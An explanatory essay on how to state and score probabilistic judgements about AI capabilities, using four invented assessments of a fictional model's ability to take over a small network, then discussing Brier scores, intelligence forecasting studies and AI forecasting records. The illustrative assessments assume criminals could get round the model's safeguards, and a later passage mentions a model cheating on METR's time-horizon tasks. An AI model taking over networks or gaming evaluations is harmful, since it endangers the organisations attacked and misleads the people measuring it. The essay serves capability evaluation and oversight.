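The four illustrative statements below use an invented model, tests and numbers. All four assess whether model X, once it has a foothold in a small company's unmonitored network, can take over the whole network without human help, using tools and computing power that a criminal group could afford. The percentages follow the British probability scale. X is the same in all four statements. The estimate falls when the assessor gets paid access because X's safeguards interfere with the test.

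With no access to X:

> It is likely (55–75%) that X can do this. Our confidence is low. We have not tested X, because only the developer's staff can use it. We base the estimate on the developer's last public model, which completed about half the steps of a simulated attack, and assume that X improves on it by as much as the developer's models usually do. A week's access, or a test score that we could verify, might change our estimate a lot.

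With access only to outputs that the developer has published:

> It is likely (55–75%) that X can do this. Our confidence is low. We tested 12 attack programs that the developer published as X's work, and 9 ran successfully. We infer that X can write the tools an intruder needs, but the programs do not show whether it can plan and finish a long attack. We assume that X wrote them without human help and that they are typical of its work. Complete records of several long attacks, including failures, would do most to change our estimate.

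With an ordinary paid account:

> There is a realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) that X can do this. Our confidence is low. In ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack, X refused to continue six times. In the other four, it never got past step 20. We infer that the attack is difficult for X, but the refusals reflect its safeguards, not its ability. We assume that a criminal group would have slightly better tools than ours. Ten attempts with the safeguards off could sharply raise or lower our estimate.

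With the weights and the developer's cooperation:

> It is almost certain (95% to just under 100%) that X can do this. Our confidence is high. With its safeguards off, X completed the attack in 5 of 10 attempts on one simulated network (95% interval: 19–81%) and 3 of 10 on another (7–65%). The developer's records show that neither network was in X's training data. We infer that X could take over real networks that are similarly small and weakly protected. We assume that our simulations are not much easier than those networks, and that criminals could get round the safeguards. We would lower our estimate if X repeatedly failed on copies of real company networks. We have not tested X against a security team and make no judgement about how it would do against one.

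## Can stated confidence be checked against what happened?

An assessor who has not run model X might judge it "likely (55–75%)" that X could take over a small network, then later get the weights and test whether it can. A single result shows little about the assessor, who may have judged well or been lucky. But anyone with a record of many such judgements can check whether the claims the assessor rated 65 per cent likely turned out true about 65 per cent of the time.

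Canadian intelligence analysts did very well when researchers checked their forecasts against what happened. Forecasts of AI progress have a much shorter record, and their largest known errors are underestimates. Scoring a judgement requires a probability, a clearly defined event and an outcome that someone can observe. Judgements about AI capabilities often lack at least one of these.

### Calibration and the Brier score

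*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities an assessor states and how often the judgements turn out to be true. A calibrated assessor can still be useless, because calibration doesn't require distinguishing one model from another. If 40 per cent of models have some capability, an assessor who says "40 per cent" about every model is perfectly calibrated but hasn't separated the models that have it from those that don't. Researchers call the ability to do this *discrimination*.

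The *Brier score*, which meteorologists first used to check weather forecasts, depends on both. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A judgement of 70 per cent therefore scores:

- If true: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- If false: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Assessors can expect their best score when they state the confidence they actually hold. An assessor who is 70 per cent confident and says so can expect an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent or hedging at 50 per cent would raise that to 0.25.

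Judgements worded as "may" or "cannot rule out" have no definite Brier score, because neither phrase gives a probability to compare with the outcome. If a model turns out to have the capability, a reader who took "may" to mean 20 per cent would score the judgement at 0.64, while one who took it to mean 60 per cent would score it at 0.16.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how vague wording misled President Kennedy. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30 per cent chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He thought this meant favourable odds. The invasion failed, so the private estimate gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. If a reader took the written phrase to mean 60 per cent, the score would be 0.36.

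Researchers sometimes ask other people to turn words expressing confidence into numbers, so the resulting score partly depends on how those people interpret the words. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used this method to compare 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, and concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputed this. The five analysts who supplied the numbers had first given their own forecasts on the same questions, which may have influenced how they read the reports.

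### How accurate were Canada's intelligence analysts?

One Canadian intelligence unit wrote numerical probabilities into the internal versions of its reports, though not the finished ones. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent.

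The average score has three components:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

An analyst who gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination improved on that score by 0.182, and their imperfect calibration worsened it by 0.016.

Most of the calibration error was underconfidence, which was worse for harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75 per cent to about 92, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They had chosen the size of the correction to fit the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. A simpler version of the correction turned 90 per cent into certainty, which neither the US nor the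 British intelligence scale allows.

These results cover only 39 per cent of the 3,881 judgements in the reports. A quarter of the judgements were explanations, for example of the probable cause of an event, and 15 per cent were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Among the unconditional forecasts, 16 per cent had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might". About a fifth of the numerical forecasts described the event too vaguely for coders to decide whether it had happened.

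Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving out vaguely worded forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they counted "could" and "might" as 50 per cent, the average score rose only to 0.097, which is still good. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they examined 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them. The coded forecasts were again very well calibrated, with some underconfidence, and easy topics did not seem to explain the result.

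This is strong evidence that analysts can attach meaningful probabilities to political events, but weaker evidence that they can do so for hidden capabilities. The claim that a model already has some ability is a judgement about the present, so it is more like the explanations the researchers did not score than like an election forecast.

### How much accuracy does rounding lose?

Friedman and colleagues used a much larger set of forecasts to measure how much accuracy is lost when people give categories instead of numbers. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers in a forecasting tournament made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67 per cent became 83 per cent.

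The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, so larger numbers mean a greater loss of accuracy. *Superforecasters* are the most accurate 2 per cent of participants in each year.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven bands in ICD 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
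| Two bands, like using or not using "we believe" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. If someone gives a 97 per cent chance to an event that then happens, rounding the forecast to 83 per cent raises the score from 0.001 to about 0.03, a small absolute change but a thirtyfold increase. A few questions also raise the averages. The median loss for superforecasters was 142 per cent with two bands and 1.7 per cent with the ICD 203 scale.

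Most forecasters lose very little information by using the official US scale. They lose much more if they give a confidence level instead of a probability, as in the 2007 estimate on Iran. AI developers may lose a similar amount when they judge a threshold "reached" or "not reached", since this divides all probabilities into two groups.

The volunteers forecast future events, on average 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to be at least as useful for facts about the present, which should be easier to judge, but they had no data to test this. They also assumed that readers take each term to mean the middle of its band. Readers often don't, so the words probably lose more information in practice than the study estimated.

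### Does rigorous analysis produce better forecasts?

Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, tested whether reports that follow the US directive ICD 203 more closely also contain more accurate predictions. They rated 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces on seven of the directive's nine standards, then checked the predictions against what had happened.

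More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation was only weak to moderate (−0.36, negative because a lower Brier score means less error). The link was clearer when the researchers looked only at whether a prediction was on the right side of 50 per cent. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed prediction, the successful one would have the higher rigour rating about three times in four.

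Better trainees may simply be both more rigorous and more accurate, so this does not show that rigour causes accuracy. Four of the seven standards, including describing sources and separating assumptions from judgements, had no significant relationship with the Brier score. Those practices are still worthwhile because they let readers check the reasoning.

About a quarter of the forecasts were "50–50", and the reports containing them were less rigorous than the successful ones. The events given these odds happened only 28 per cent of the time. Each 50–50 forecast had a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happened, whereas forecasting 28 per cent every time would have averaged 0.20 (lower is better). The trainees seem to have used "even chance" partly to mean that they did not know.

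The trainees' average score was 0.185, far worse than the Canadian analysts' 0.074, but the trainees had less experience and could use only open sources. The 0.185 figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the components that Manger and van der Weide publish add up to about 0.16, and rounding does not explain the difference.

### Did experts underestimate AI progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast AI progress. In late 2025 it asked them what the best score by any model would be on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

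The forecast was clearly too low, but the size of the error is uncertain. *LiveCodeBench Pro* explains that the benchmark's creators continually add new problems to reduce the chance that models have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 was scored on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and it might do worse on a later set. A reader commenting on the institute's post counted only 15 problems in the hard set, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set that small, the experts' forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems, which is about three too low.

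The 14 per cent is also a predicted test score, not a probability, so it has no Brier score. A well-calibrated expert's median forecast should be too low half the time. To find out whether the experts were overconfident, the institute would have to check how often results fell outside the ranges they considered likely.

The next comparison also uses METR's time horizon, but for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time instead of half. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. When the survey opened in April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

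The record was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. The forecasts can't be scored until the year ends, but the record can only rise, and another doubling would take it past six hours.

Forecasts have sometimes been closer than this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey was about right for two tests and fairly close for two more. On Cybench, a test of cyber skills, it was 20 percentage points too low, apparently in part because some respondents did not extend the existing trend. Epoch AI later raised the result for one of the other tests, OSWorld, from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent, so the result used to score a forecast can change after the scoring.

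Older forecasts included a much bigger surprise. In July 2025 AI systems achieved gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. A tournament with 172 questions will produce some surprises even if everyone is well calibrated, so this one does not prove that the forecasters were bad at judging AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions on AI and other risks that had resolved by mid-2025.

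Forecasts of how soon AI would match the best human forecasters also differed widely. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. At the time, the best model in the institute's test trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably caught up. Cowen's forecast was much closer, though Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

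### Recording a judgement before testing

AI assessors can often find out within days whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may wait years or never learn. Before getting access to a model, assessors could write down a probability, the exact test, the tools, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring them. They could then run the test and publish both the forecast and the result.

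Suppose the assessor of model X had given a 65 per cent chance that X, with its safeguards off, would complete the simulated attack at least once in ten attempts. X then completed it five times, so the forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12. A colleague who had said 30 per cent would score 0.49.

Checking past estimates would help most with systems that the assessor never gets to test. If an analyst's estimates of unreleased Chinese models usually proved right once the weights came out, policymakers would have a reason to trust that analyst's estimate of a model that stays secret. The analyst's record might be a less reliable guide to secret models, because developers choose which models to release and those they withhold may be unusual.

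Several assessors have done part of this:

- METR and the Forecasting Research Institute recorded predictions by eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI that speeds up AI research. The predictions, in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), concern the effects of such AI, not whether a particular model is capable of it.
- Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she checked them against new measurements ten months early and found her software forecasts much too conservative.
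- CAISI committed to its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, but did not publish a prediction of the scores.
- AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. That was wrong, but without a probability nobody can say how wrong. It would score 0.36 if AISI had been 60 per cent sure and 0.81 if it had been 90 per cent sure.

In none of these examples did an assessor record a probability for a specific model before getting access to it and then publish a score afterwards. An institute that already plans to run an evaluation could do this with little extra work. The risk of embarrassment may discourage some assessors, but Cotra's example shows that a person can publish a bad forecast and explain what went wrong.

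### What makes the scores misleading

A failed test rarely confirms that a model lacks a capability, so accurate estimates can look wrong. Suppose an assessor gives each of 100 models a 20 per cent chance of having a capability, and 20 have it, but tests reveal it in only 14. If the assessor scores only the confirmed cases, all 14 models have the capability, and 20 per cent looks far too low even though it was exactly right. If the assessor counts every other model as lacking the capability, the rate is 14 per cent, and the estimate looks too high. Assessors can avoid this problem by forecasting the test result instead, because a failed test is then a definite outcome. But a good record at predicting test results doesn't prove that an assessor is equally good at judging capabilities the tests miss.

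Measuring calibration takes many judgements. If a perfectly calibrated assessor rates 20 claims at 70 per cent, anywhere from 10 to 18 could easily turn out true. Measuring the share that turn out true to within about 10 percentage points would take around 80 claims, and more if the errors are related. If AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, forecasts about programming, mathematics and cyber attacks may all be too low for the same reason, so several misses in one year are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they seem.

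The definition of success may also be unclear. In early 2026, prices in Manifold's prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* implied a 5 per cent chance that METR would measure a time horizon of more than 50 hours that year. METR later gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating. If that model's horizon were the year's longest, the forecast's Brier score would be 0.003 using the lowest figure (11.3 hours) and 0.90 using either of the others. The market's rules refer to the horizon "as measured by METR", which does not settle which figure counts. A similar problem arises if a developer rewords a capability threshold after an assessor has made a forecast. The assessor should then score the forecast against the original wording.

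Warnings create a different problem because they can prevent the event they predict. If the NCSC warned that AI-assisted break-ins were likely and firms patched their systems in time, the break-ins might never happen, and a useful warning would get a poor score. An assessor could make the forecast conditional on firms doing nothing, but then nobody could score it if firms acted. This problem affects capability forecasts less. A firm that patches its network does not change what the model can do on a fixed test network, so an assessor can score a forecast of the model's performance there even if the warning works.
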